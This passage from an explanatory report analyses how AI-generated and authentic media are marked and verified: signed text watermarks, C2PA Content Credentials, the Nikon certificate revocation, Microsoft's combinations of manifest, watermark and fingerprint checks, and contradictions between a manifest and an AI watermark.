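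The paper's formal condition is even stricter, and impossible to satisfy as printed. It requires at least $4\sqrt{1/2-\epsilon}$ bits of entropy per bit of text, with $\epsilon$ below a quarter, which is always more than 2, but a bit of text can have at most 1 bit of entropy. The cause appears to be a loose estimate of how often text and code disagree, since perfectly random text would carry the code without errors. A tighter estimate should repair the theorem for very unpredictable text, but not for ordinary prose.

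The public version handles predictable text by making its pieces longer, which requires more text and makes the mark more fragile, as described above. The signature remains unforgeable whatever the entropy of the text, so on predictable text the mark tends to disappear rather than become easier to forge.

### Signature length and the 96-bit hash

For the flood report's 4,000-bit blocks and a tolerance of 200 changed bits, the formula gives a minimum of about 1,140 bits for the hash. Adding a 256-bit cryptographic hash and a 512-bit ordinary signature brings the total to about 1,900 bits, almost half the length of the block that must carry it.

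NeuralHash, by comparison, uses 96 bits for a whole photograph. If a property-preserving hash of a 4,000-bit block had only 96 bits, it could tolerate at most nine changed bits, or about one replaced word. Perceptual hashes can be much shorter and tolerate much more because they are only meant to ensure that similar inputs usually have similar hashes. Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, note that known mathematical limits make it unlikely that perceptual hashes can reach a negligible error rate. A property-preserving hash avoids these limits partly by using a separate procedure to compare hashes instead of comparing them directly, but it has to be longer as a result.

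Better engineering won't shorten the hash much. Lin and colleagues show that their hash is close to the shortest possible for their approach, and Fleischhacker and colleagues prove that any property-preserving hash for Hamming distance must grow roughly in proportion to the number of differences it tolerates.

### Pictures

The same method should work for pictures if a suitable hash exists. The company would sign a hash of the picture and hide the signature in the pixels. Fairoze and colleagues tried this with neural networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, hoping that two lists would be close only if the pictures looked alike. They found it easy to construct pictures that look different but have similar lists, which made the guarantee meaningless even though the signature scheme remained secure.

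Counting differing bits, as Lin and colleagues do for text, doesn't suit pictures. If a pixel's brightness rises from 127 to 128, nobody can see the difference, but all eight bits change, from 01111111 to 10000000. Asghar and colleagues built a property-preserving hash for the $\ell_1$ distance, which adds up how much each colour value has changed. Their method guarantees that two pictures within the chosen distance always match, however an attacker selects them, which protects against removal by small changes to the pixels.

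This hash doesn't give the same protection against forgery. Asghar and colleagues estimate that two arbitrary colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, differing by more than the limit, would match by mistake with a probability below $2^{-51}$. They support the estimate with simulations but don't prove it, and it doesn't cover an attacker who studies the function and searches for a matching pair. They discuss evidence that such a search would take a lot of computation, but they don't prove that it is infeasible. A match found this way is the second possibility in Lin and colleagues' argument, a genuine signature that passes on the wrong content, and a signature built on this hash would have no proof against it.

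The hash is also long. For a picture of that size it has 258,889 bits, compared with about 1.2 million for the uncompressed picture. The hash tolerates a total change of about 15,000 brightness steps. Asghar and colleagues calculate that even the best possible hash that tolerates this much change would need at least 72,754 bits.

Distance in pixels is also a poor measure of how different two pictures look. The picture has 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 255. Raising every value by one makes no visible difference, but it adds up to a change of 150,528, ten times the limit, so the check would reject the picture. To tolerate that change, this method would need a hash of about 2.6 million bits, more than twice as long as the picture itself. But somebody could change a digit in the date on a small street sign by making 20 pixels lighter and 20 darker by 100 steps in each colour. That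 comes to 12,000, which is within the limit, so the check would accept the false date.

Lin and colleagues suggest hashing the compressed "latent" form from which a diffusion model makes a picture, since researchers often take it to capture the picture's meaning. Hashes for the kind of distance this would need exist under a recently proposed assumption, but Lin and colleagues doubt that such hashes are practical yet. It is also unknown whether closeness in the latent form would match human judgement better than the neural networks that Fairoze and colleagues tested.

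The signature would not fit into today's image watermarks. SynthID-O carries 136 bits, about a quarter the length of an ordinary digital signature and far shorter than any of these hashes. A company that wanted to sign its pictures now would have to keep the signature outside the pixels, in a record attached to the file or in a database.

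## C2PA Content Credentials: signed manifests that record edits

The standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) stores the signature in a manifest attached to the file, rather than in the pixels. The signature is an ordinary one, so even the smallest change invalidates it. When somebody edits a signed picture with software that supports the standard, the software writes and signs a second manifest listing the edits, and keeps the first as part of the picture's history. The original signature doesn't have to survive the edits because the edited file gets its own.

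C2PA, a coalition that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, calls a manifest a Content Credential. It first published its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, in December 2021. Version 2.3, dated January 2026, added live video and plain text files, and version 2.4 followed in April 2026. C2PA reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have working applications of the standard.

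### Assertions, claim and signature

According to a white paper by C2PA (2025), a manifest has three parts. *Assertions* are statements about the file, such as which camera took a photograph or what somebody did to it afterwards. The *claim* is a structure that ties the assertions together, and the *claim signature* is a digital signature on the claim.

The standard defines 20 kinds of assertion, and companies can add their own. Every ordinary manifest must contain two of them. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the other is the hard binding, a cryptographic hash of the file. If the company with the flooded street signed its generator's pictures this way, each manifest would contain the action "created" and a code indicating that a trained algorithm made the content.

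Hashes lock these parts together. Let $x$ be the picture data, $a_1, \dots, a_n$ the assertions, $H$ a cryptographic hash function and $sk$ the signer's secret key. In simplified form, the software computes

$$b = H(x), \qquad c = \big(H(a_1), \dots, H(a_n)\big), \qquad \sigma = \operatorname{Sign}_{sk}(c).$$

It stores $b$ in one of the assertions, $c$ in the claim and $\sigma$ as the claim signature. If a forger paints a boat into the flooded street, the picture's hash no longer equals $b$. If the forger then replaces $b$ with the new hash, that assertion's hash no longer matches the claim. Changing the claim as well invalidates the signature, and only the holder of $sk$ can make a new one.

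Since version 2.0 of the standard, from January 2024, the signer has been hardware or software, not a person. A manifest on a news photograph therefore shows which product signed it. A newspaper needs an extension to the standard to name the photographer.

People can remove some assertions later. C2PA gives the example of a human rights organisation that receives footage of police violence and deletes the details that identify the person who filmed it. The software then adds a signed note of what kind of information it removed. The software must not remove the list of actions or the hard binding, because without them nobody could follow the file's history or check its data.

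### What a validator checks

A *validator* is a program that reads and checks a manifest. C2PA distinguishes three results in its security considerations. A file is *well-formed* if the validator can read it without errors. It is *valid* if the signature also matches, the signer's certificate is within its validity period and nobody has revoked it. It is *trusted* if the certificate also leads back to an authority that the validator recognises.

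A certificate is a document in which a certificate authority confirms that a key belongs to a particular signer. Web browsers also use certificates to check websites. C2PA maintains its own Trust List of approved authorities, and validators can add others. The list matters because anyone can generate a key pair and sign a made-up manifest. The signature would be mathematically valid, but its certificate would not trace back to an authority on the list.

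A photograph may still matter after its signing certificate expires. C2PA addresses this with a trusted timestamp, a signed statement from a separate authority that the manifest existed at a certain time. A validator can use it to confirm that the certificate was still valid when the camera signed. A camera without an internet connection can't get a timestamp immediately, but someone can add one later if the certificate hasn't expired.

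A signed image can stop passing validation even if nobody changes the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image from a pilot programme of the Arizona Secretary of State, which passed in January 2025 and failed a year later. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, longer than this image remained valid. The researchers also found that nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. When they replaced the timestamp on a signed image, validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

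### A cropped news photograph

C2PA's guidance for implementers uses a newspaper photograph as an example. A photojournalist takes it with a camera that supports the standard, so the file already has a manifest when it reaches the media desk. An editor opens it, crops it and adds a vignette, which darkens the edges.

The editing software then writes a new manifest. It records the original photograph as an *ingredient*, C2PA's term for a file or other input used to make the current one, and marks it as the parent. The manifest's first action is "opened", which points to the original, followed by the actions for the crop and the vignette. The software also hashes the edited file for a new hard binding and signs the manifest with its own key. The camera's manifest stays in the file, but the picture now has to match the hash in the newest manifest, called the *active* manifest.

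The new signature is as valid as the old one however much the picture changes, even if the editor crops away 80% of the photograph. The check accepts no deviation from the signed file, so a forger has no tolerance for small changes to exploit. However, the editor has to use software that supports the standard.

Ingredients can also be components, such as clips in a longer video, or inputs, such as a prompt given to an image generator. Recording ingredients avoids the misleading attribution that a watermark can give when it survives an AI edit. If somebody turned the company's image of a flooded street into one of a burning street, the manifest would list the original image as an ingredient under the company's signature and the fire as an AI edit under the editing tool's signature.

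Someone who receives the cropped photograph can't repeat every check, though. The file usually contains the original photograph's manifest but not the photograph itself, which is needed to check the camera's hash. C2PA therefore requires the editing software to validate an ingredient when somebody adds it and to record the result. Anyone who later wants to know whether the crop started from the camera's photograph has to trust that record.

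The list of actions is also coarse. The manifest may record only that an image was cropped, whether the crop tidied up the composition or cut an important person out of the scene. A thumbnail of the original, an optional assertion, would show the difference if the software included it and nobody removed it.

C2PA recommends writing a manifest only at significant moments, such as export, partly because fewer manifests are easier to check. Some edits may also go unrecorded because the tool doesn't support the standard. C2PA's explainer describes a file that somebody crops in such a tool and later opens in one that does. The crop breaks the hard binding. When the second tool signs the file, its signer "implicitly attests to the crop action", and C2PA considers that the file can still be trusted on the basis of that signer. This is generous, since the signer may not know about the crop. Version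 2.3 recommends that software state whether its list of actions is complete, which would at least warn readers of such gaps.

### Hard binding and recompression

C2PA recommends SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function with a 256-bit output, for the hard binding. Saving a photograph again as a JPEG rounds some of its stored values differently. The picture may look the same, but its bytes differ, and about half of the 256 bits in the hash change. The number of changed bits doesn't show how much the picture changed, so a validator can't use a threshold to distinguish a messaging app's compression from a new date on the street sign. This strictness would help protect the flood notice from the text examples, because deleting the word "not" would make its hard binding fail.

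The standard offers five kinds of hard binding for different file types. Formats such as JPEG and PNG store their data in labelled segments, or boxes, and the recommended method hashes these boxes by name. For long videos, software can store a separate hash for each portion, so a player can check the part it has downloaded without waiting for the rest.

The hash can't cover the whole file, because the file contains the manifest and the manifest contains the hash. The software therefore lists the bytes to leave out and hashes everything else. C2PA advises against listing the covered bytes instead, because attackers could then add content that changes what viewers see without changing any covered byte.

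Those exclusions can leave too much of a file unprotected. Since version 2.2, from May 2025, software may leave ordinary metadata uncovered, which lets people later delete private details such as a location. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the GPS location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a validator accepted the file and displayed the false location. Somebody could use this to make a genuine photograph of a flood appear to come from another city without altering a pixel. Storing the location in an assertion would avoid this weakness, since the claim covers every assertion. The researchers want the binding to protect the whole file and suggest using additional signatures when somebody needs to remove private data.

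### Recovering a manifest after a platform strips it

Most manifests are lost before anyone can check them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip them from files. C2PA addresses this with the *Durable Content Credential*, a manifest that people can recover through a soft binding.

The publisher stores a copy of the manifest in a searchable database, called a *manifest repository*, and links it to the picture approximately. The publisher can hide an identifier in the picture as an invisible watermark, which a reader's software extracts and looks up. The software can also search the repository by the picture's fingerprint, which C2PA regards as a fallback for pictures without a watermark.

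This way, the watermark only needs to carry an identifier. SynthID-O's 136 bits are far too few for a signature, but they can hold a 128-bit identifier of the kind C2PA gives every manifest, with eight bits left for error correction. The signature stays in the repository, where compression can't damage it.

C2PA's guidance gives an example of how a reader might recover a missing manifest. A news agency publishes a photojournalist's picture with a soft binding and stores the manifest in a repository run by several news organisations. A reader finds a resized copy on social media, without a manifest, and submits it through a browser plug-in. The service returns the matching entries, and the reader checks that the pictures match and reads the history. Publishing to a repository is voluntary, so a missing entry proves little. C2PA also advises repository operators to let creators withdraw or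 redact entries, because a manifest may contain private information.

A repository can also reveal that a manifest has been replaced. In another example from the guidance, somebody replaces the manifest of an old video of civil unrest and presents the video as recent. A news producer searches by soft binding and finds the original manifest, whose signed assertions have an earlier timestamp. Both signatures may be valid, so the producer has to decide which manifest to believe.

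C2PA doesn't allow a soft binding to replace a hard one because of collisions. According to its guidance, a hard binding, which every ordinary manifest must have, "prevents collision-based attacks associated with soft bindings". Without one, a forger could attach a genuine manifest to a different picture made to have the same perceptual hash. C2PA's security document also warns that soft bindings "may associate C2PA provenance with multiple assets, and vice versa".

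But the hard binding can't confirm that a recovered manifest belongs to a copy on social media, because the copy has different bytes from the file that the agency signed and its hash won't match. Only the soft binding and the reader's own visual comparison connect the copy with its history, so collisions are a risk whenever people use the repository to recover a manifest. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites security research in which soft-binding collisions let specially made content inherit a genuine history.

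C2PA has two partial remedies. It recommends that a person review every match from a fingerprint search. For watermarks, the publisher can store a fingerprint of the picture in the manifest, and the reader's software compares it with a fingerprint of the copy. This is much like the second check Google's researchers considered for SynthID. If a forger copied the watermark from the company's picture of a flooded street onto a stranger's holiday photo, the watermark's identifier would lead to the flood picture's manifest, but the fingerprints would not match.

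Neither remedy reliably detects a subtle forgery, such as a new date on the street sign. The recovered manifest is genuine, but it describes the picture before the change.

### True statements, missing statements, missing manifests

C2PA says it doesn't judge whether the statements in a manifest are true. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged accident, and a careless or dishonest company can label AI output as a photograph. According to *Authenticated Contradictions*, several national cybersecurity agencies also note in guidance that the standard doesn't stop legitimate signers from signing misleading statements. A valid manifest can also contradict a watermark in the same picture.

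A manifest may also omit statements about a file's history. The guidance discourages replacing that history with a new manifest but accepts some reasons for it, such as a publisher wanting to remove all details of how a photograph was taken and edited and leave only its own name. The new manifest can be valid and trusted, but the reader learns only that this publisher released the picture.

C2PA also "does not offer any protection against the complete removal" of manifests, according to its security document, which refers readers to soft bindings. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials. Adding a manifest is optional, and C2PA doesn't want people to treat all unsigned media as less trustworthy. As long as most genuine photographs have no manifest, people can infer almost nothing about a picture from the lack of one.

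A manifest is easy to remove and hard to forge, the reverse of a robust watermark such as Video Seal. However, how hard it is to forge depends on the signer, as Nikon's experience in 2025 showed.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released a firmware update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs to the C2PA standard through the new Nikon Authenticity Service. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators whose work must be highly trustworthy. Eight days after the release, the company confirmed a fault and suspended the service.

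The photographer Adam Horshack discovered that the Nikon Z6 III would sign pictures it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that he first got it to sign a photograph from an uncertified camera, and within weeks an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

Horshack didn't have to break the hash function or steal Nikon's key, because the camera signed an image it should not have signed. The manifest contained the correct hash of the pug picture, and the signature and certificate were genuine. Lin and colleagues' proof for text watermarks has the same limit. It rules out signatures that the company never issued, but it assumes that the company signs only its own output.

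Nikon told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Users could no longer rely on the credentials of any photograph they had signed, because a signature on a real photograph looked the same as the one on the pug. The suspension had stopped only new certificates, so a camera that already had one could keep signing until it next connected to Nikon's online service.

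Revoking a certificate has an effect only if validators check for revocation. PetaPixel found that the available tools didn't check by default, although the code for it existed. When Horshack turned the check on, his forged pictures failed validation. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make it the default. In 2026, after Nikon had revoked the certificate, Golaszewski and colleagues tested an AI picture that the camera had signed. Adobe's checker reported the signature as valid, another conforming validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

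The standard makes this revocation check optional to protect privacy. C2PA's permitted protocol has the validator ask the certificate authority about a specific certificate, which can reveal to the authority something about what people are viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues argue for downloading a complete list of revoked certificates instead, since a download doesn't reveal which entry someone needed. C2PA forbids such lists and recommends storing the certificate's status in the manifest when the camera signs, or adding it afterwards. A status stored at signing wouldn't have exposed the pug image, because Nikon had not yet revoked any certificates.

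Nikon had still not restored the service in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Other manufacturers have added checks on what the camera is photographing. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* records depth information, which can show that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject rather than a picture on a screen.

### The conformance programme

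C2PA has set up a conformance programme to decide which products qualify for a certificate from the authorities on its Trust List. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the programme covers products that write manifests, validators that read them and certificate authorities. An applicant signs a legal agreement, submits diagrams and documentation, and answers questions from the programme's staff. C2PA publishes a list of the products it accepts.

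Products that write manifests receive one of two assurance levels, which indicate how confident people can be that the product signs only what it should. Applicants must describe how their product generates and stores its keys and how it prevents misuse. SSL.com, a certificate seller, explains in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that level 1 is more flexible, while level 2 requires stricter controls, including protection built into the hardware. The certificate authority writes the level into the signing certificate, so anyone who checks a picture can see it. A device may get a lower level than its model's maximum, depending on its state when the authority issues the certificate.

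Keeping the key in secure hardware makes it harder to copy, but Horshack didn't need to copy it. The requirement relevant to a case like Nikon's is that the product must protect pictures and assertions from capture until signing, so that nobody can substitute different ones. A reviewer would probably not notice such a gap from diagrams, since a user found Nikon's by experimenting with the camera.

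Golaszewski and colleagues consider the programme too weak. They found that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves, that nobody examines the source code, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. Both validators that gave contradictory results on the Nikon picture had passed certification.

Their overall verdict, that the standard achieves none of its security goals, is too sweeping for everyday cases. They don't dispute the cryptography. Any working validator will still catch a forger who changes the pixels of a signed photograph without having a compromised key. The verdict holds for forgers who have such a key or who tamper with parts of the file that the signature doesn't cover.

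Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3, as did Google in the Pixel 10 Pro, but the researchers report that version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on Content Credentials for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until validators have to check for revoked certificates and independent auditors test the certified products.

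## Microsoft's 60 combinations: linking manifests, watermarks and fingerprints

A signed manifest is hard to forge but easily lost, while a robust watermark usually stays with the file but was easy to copy in several tests. Young and colleagues asked what a company gains by putting both on the same file, keeping a fingerprint, and linking all three to one stored record. They listed the combinations of results that the three checks could return for a file, including those that known attacks and ordinary errors would produce, and judged how far a validator could trust each one. They did not attack any real files.

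They assumed favourable conditions, in which the company generates and signs its content on well-protected servers and keeps every manifest in a database searchable by watermark identifier or fingerprint.

### How the combinations arise

The manifest check has three possible results: the file has a manifest whose hash matches, a manifest whose hash doesn't match, or no manifest. The watermark check has five. The detector may find a watermark that leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file, one that leads to a stored manifest whose hash doesn't match, or one that has no manifest in the database. It may also find no watermark, or be out of service. The fingerprint check has the same five possible results.

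That makes 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 combinations, of which Young and colleagues list 60. Most of the other 15 make no sense. For instance, if a watermark leads to a manifest whose hash matches the file, the file is an unchanged original, so its fingerprint should also be in the database.

The table sorts the 60 into five groups. Each combination belongs to the first row that fits it.

| What the checks find | Combinations | Confidence |
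|---|---|---|
| The attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file | 16 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file | 4 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash doesn't match | 10 | Low |
| The fingerprint is in the database | 18 | Lowest |
| None of these | 12 | Provenance cannot be asserted |

Only 20 of the 60 combinations give high confidence, which the AI news site The Decoder called sobering in *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. The 20 are kinds of result, so they don't show what share of pictures can be authenticated with high confidence. Sixteen of them are the same case, a valid attached manifest, listed once for each set of watermark and fingerprint results that leaves the verdict unchanged. Young and colleagues expect most files to end up with no provenance until more companies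 sign their content.

### Two ways to reach high confidence

Suppose a newsroom receives the company's picture of a flooded street, unchanged since the company signed it. The validator confirms that the signature is valid, that the signer is on the trust list and that the hash in the manifest matches the picture. It then doesn't need to look for a watermark or a fingerprint.

If somebody deletes the manifest but leaves the picture data alone, the validator reads the watermark, uses its identifier to fetch the stored manifest, and compares the hash in that manifest with the hash of the file. If they match, the newsroom has the picture that the company signed. This also works if somebody has replaced the manifest, because the picture's hash will match the one in the stored manifest but not the one in the false manifest.

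High confidence means that the file is the one the signer signed and that nobody has changed the signer's statements since. Whether the statements are true depends on the signer. According to Young and colleagues, Microsoft can vouch for what a manifest states only if it both generated and signed the file on its servers.

### The watermark finds the record and the exact hash decides

A watermark that tolerates edits is easier to forge, and Young and colleagues avoid this problem by never treating the watermark as proof. If a forger copies the watermark from the flooded street onto a stranger's holiday photo, the validator will fetch the flood picture's manifest, find that its hash doesn't match the photo, and report low confidence, however good the copy is. To get a false high-confidence result, the forger would need a signature from a trusted signer or a different picture with the same cryptographic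 hash.

The drawback is that harmless edits fail too. A recompressed copy of the flooded street gets the same low-confidence result as one with a new date on the street sign, even if the watermark leads to the right manifest. A matching fingerprint doesn't distinguish the two either, since both copies may have one.

Looking up a manifest through the watermark therefore gives high confidence only if the picture data is unchanged. In principle, a company could find an unchanged file without a watermark by searching its database for the file's cryptographic hash. The watermark is more useful for edited copies, where it leads an investigator to the original, but Young and colleagues rate those cases as low confidence.

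An edited picture regains high confidence only if whoever edited it signs the new version. A newspaper can do this with editing software that supports C2PA, and social media sites could do it too. Young and colleagues suggest that these sites preserve the manifests on uploaded files and explore adding new ones when they transform a picture. A site that strips manifests and recompresses every picture moves them all out of the high-confidence group, however good the watermark is. Signing the recompressed copies would keep them in it.

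### What the public sees

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, because people may put too much trust in weaker ones. If a tool shows low-confidence results, it should clearly set them apart. Forensic investigators should have access to all results, since they can treat a watermark match as one piece of evidence among several.

This is safe, but a reader who uploads a screenshot of the flooded street would learn nothing, even if the watermark were intact and the company could be almost certain that its generator made the picture. Young and colleagues acknowledge that tools must either show reliable results for less content or less reliable results for more content. They also expect that as manifests become common, people may grow suspicious of media without them. That could discredit genuine recordings, such as footage of human rights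 abuses from places where nobody had a suitable device.

The European Commission's code of practice leaves companies less choice. Signatories must offer a detector for every kind of mark they use, and must give the public access if people may come across the content. The code allows an exception for watermarks in plain text, but not in pictures. Signatories must also make detection robust to screenshots, cropping and recompression, all of which destroy the exact match. They would therefore have to report results that Young and colleagues would rather keep for investigators. But the detector must indicate, as far as technically feasible, whether a result rests on a manifest, a watermark or something else, which gives readers some way to tell strong evidence from weak.

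### Why fingerprints are for investigators

No combination reaches high confidence through a fingerprint. Several pictures can share the same fingerprint, so a person has to review the matches. The reviewer needs an image to compare, and storing a thumbnail of every picture costs far more than storing a short string. Video adds to the storage cost because a company may need a hash for every frame as well as for the soundtrack.

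Young and colleagues also warn that an attacker can prepare a picture before it enters the database, so that the company itself registers a fingerprint that matches another picture the attacker has chosen. An intruder could add or delete entries in the database.

Young and colleagues grade fingerprints more strictly than their own reasoning requires, though. In eight of the 60 combinations, only the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose exact hash matches the file. They rate these as low or lowest confidence and call several of them possible matches that need human review. But an exact match proves that the file is identical to the signed one, whichever mark led to the record. Some of the eight deserve a closer look, because an unchanged original should also have a readable watermark and the detector didn't find one. In two of the eight, however, the watermark detector was unavailable,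 so there is little reason to doubt the match.

Fingerprints are most useful to investigators when somebody has removed both the manifest and the watermark. A fingerprint may still lead to the stored original, and comparing the original with the copy shows what has changed.

### What the strongest attackers can still do

Young and colleagues expect that the most advanced attackers, such as those working for governments, can defeat all three techniques even where companies use the best available versions. They don't explain how. A stolen key or a compromised signing device would be enough, without breaking the cryptographic hash.

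In one of Microsoft's scenarios, somebody removes the marks from an AI-generated picture and adds a new manifest, signed with a stolen certificate, attributing it to a camera. A validator will reject the picture if the theft is known and the trust list is up to date. Otherwise the picture passes with high confidence. The Nikon camera's signed picture of a pug flying an aeroplane would have passed too, until Nikon revoked the certificate.

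The risk depends on where the signing happens. The owner of a personal computer can usually replace or alter any program on it, including the one that writes manifests. Security hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using the key. Signing is safer on phones, because Android and iOS can detect whether somebody has unlocked the operating system and can shield the signing program from other apps and from the phone's owner.

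Young and colleagues conclude that an offline camera or recorder can't provide high confidence without a secure enclave, a part of the hardware isolated from the rest of the system. They still recommend that public tools show valid manifests from offline devices, with some measure to keep people from relying on them too much. When their study appeared, C2PA had not yet published guidance on how to display these differences in security.

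When all marks are missing, Young and colleagues fall back on AI detectors, which look for signs of AI generation in the content itself. They estimate that Microsoft's own detectors are about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Others have found that freely available image detectors do much worse, with precision below 70% on difficult test images. Better detectors also carry a new risk, because people are more likely to believe them when they are wrong.

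Hany Farid, the co-developer of PhotoDNA, was not involved in the study. According to The Decoder, he thinks wide adoption of the study's framework would make it "significantly harder" to deceive the public, although skilled individuals and governments could still get around it. Microsoft had made no binding commitment to follow the recommendations.

### Real photographs that look fake

Young and colleagues call it a *reversal attack* when someone makes authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. Some of these attacks don't require forging or removing a mark. In Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*, Jessica Young describes a real photograph of a sporting event where 80% of the crowd are cheering for the home team. Supporters of the away team claim the crowd is fake. Somebody then uses an AI tool to make one insignificant change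 to a person in the corner of the picture, and current checking methods report the photograph as AI-generated.

Every mark in this example is genuine, as when a newspaper retouches a real flood photograph with AI. The deception works because a checking tool labels partly AI-edited content simply as "AI", so even an unforgeable watermark would not prevent it.

Young and colleagues propose showing people where the edit is. A C2PA manifest can record the area an editing tool changed, which the standard calls a *region of interest*, and can include a thumbnail of the original. A reader who sees both can tell that AI altered one spectator and left the rest of the crowd alone.

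This helps only if the manifest reaches the reader. If the attacker posts a screenshot of the edited photograph, the manifest is lost but the watermark may survive. A tool that reads only watermarks, like Google's public detector, would then report that AI made or edited the picture. A tool that shows only high-confidence results would show nothing, which doesn't show that the photograph is real. An investigator could use the watermark to find the stored manifest and explain what happened, but by then many people may have seen the false claim.

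Platforms also differ widely in what they show. Young and colleagues give the example of a picture from Microsoft's image generator with a manifest attached. LinkedIn displayed the Content Credentials icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the uploader chose to add one, so it depended on the uploader's honesty.

A map of the edit shows where something changed, but not whether the change matters. Changing the date on the street sign affects a smaller area than brightening the sky but matters much more. Young and colleagues leave this judgement to the reader. They also note that some phone apps use AI to touch up photographs without the user realising, so many photographs shared in good faith will have such edits in their history.

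A false date can also come from ordinary camera metadata, which is unsigned, so someone could edit it to present a photograph of an old flood as a current one. A validator that reads only signed manifests and watermarks ignores the false date. Young and colleagues worry that legislation could undo this protection by requiring platforms to display any provenance data in a widely adopted format, since unsigned metadata also uses such formats.

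### A valid manifest beside an AI watermark

Two marks on the same file can also contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) examined AI-generated pictures with a watermark that identifies them as AI-made and a valid manifest that records only an edit. They say the C2PA standard doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made a picture. Programs that check manifests don't look for watermarks, and watermark detectors don't read manifests, so each check passes on its own.

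The researchers generated 500 pictures with the open model Stable Diffusion XL and marked them with a 256-bit message using Pixel Seal, Meta's watermark. They counted the watermark as present if bit accuracy exceeded 0.75. If the bits decoded from unmarked pictures behaved like coin flips, fewer than one such picture in a quadrillion would exceed that threshold.

They then signed the pictures with one of two manifests. The honest manifest stated that Stable Diffusion had created the picture and that a trained algorithm was its source. The misleading one stated that a program called PhotoEditor had edited the picture, and left out the source. Some pictures also went through an everyday edit before signing. Together with unmarked and unsigned pictures, this made seven sets of 500:

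| Manifest | Watermark | Edit before signing | Lowest bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | None | 0.41 (average 0.50) |
| None | Yes | None | 0.97 |
| Honest | Yes | None | 0.97 |
| Misleading | Yes | None | 0.97 |
| Misleading | Yes | JPEG compression to 80% quality | 0.97 |
| Misleading | Yes | 10% crop, enlarged to the old size | 0.90 |
| Misleading | Yes | Simulated screenshot | 0.91 |

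The researchers submitted one of the pictures to the public Content Credentials validator with each manifest. The site identified the picture as AI-generated when the manifest was accurate, but showed a human edit and didn't mention AI when it was misleading.

Nemecek and colleagues propose a joint check that raises an alarm when a picture carries an AI watermark but its valid manifest doesn't disclose AI. The check classified all 3,500 pictures correctly, including the 2,000 whose manifest and watermark contradicted each other.

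That perfect score came from an easy test. Unmarked pictures scored around 0.50 and every marked one scored at least 0.90, which left a wide gap for the threshold. The researchers attribute the result to how well Pixel Seal survived these edits. They also knew which watermark to look for and which message it contained. A newsroom would have to use the detector of every company that might have made the picture, and companies keep many of those detectors private.

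The manifests were artificial too. The researchers signed them with a certificate they had issued themselves, and the public validator flagged the issuer as unrecognised. In C2PA's terms, the manifests were valid but not trusted, so the experiment doesn't show that a trusted signer would issue the misleading one. Nemecek and colleagues argue that somebody could get the same result by lightly editing an AI picture in Photoshop, but they didn't test this. They also understate the deception by describing it as the omission of a single field, because the misleading manifest replaced the name of the image model with that of an editing program.

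A bigger problem is that a contradiction doesn't show which mark is wrong. Nemecek and colleagues assume the watermark is right when they call a picture with this combination an "authenticated fake". But a genuine photograph with an accurate camera manifest would trigger the same alarm if somebody copied an AI watermark onto it. Such copying usually worked with Pixel Seal in the tests by Wei and colleagues. The joint test contained no real photographs, so it didn't cover this case.

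Microsoft's linked database could help here. If the watermark leads to a stored record of a different picture, somebody has probably copied the watermark. If it leads to a record of the same picture with a manifest that discloses AI, the newer manifest is missing that disclosure.

But Microsoft's own procedure would miss the contradiction, because the validator stops once it finds a valid attached manifest. The case is also missing from the 60 combinations. Five of the 15 combinations that Young and colleagues left out have a valid attached manifest and a watermark that leads to a record with a different hash, though they say their list isn't exhaustive.

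Those five combinations can arise without any deception. If a newspaper crops the picture of the flooded street and signs the result, the watermark will lead to the company's original manifest, whose hash no longer matches. The marks agree if the newspaper's manifest lists the company's picture as an ingredient, and contradict each other if the newspaper hides the AI origin. A joint check therefore has to cover the file's whole history, not just its newest manifest.

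Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require signing software to check for existing watermarks before it issues a manifest, though the software would need access to other companies' detectors. Young and colleagues suggest research into shared databases where platforms could compare an uploaded manifest with the one they would expect. Neither proposal helps if somebody has already removed the watermark. The misleading manifest is then the only mark left, which Nemecek and colleagues consider arguably more dangerous than a contradiction between manifest and watermark.

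So far, few generators have produced pictures with both marks. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used labels like C2PA's. More pictures should carry both in future, because the EU's code of practice asks its signatories to combine them.

### What the law asks of marks

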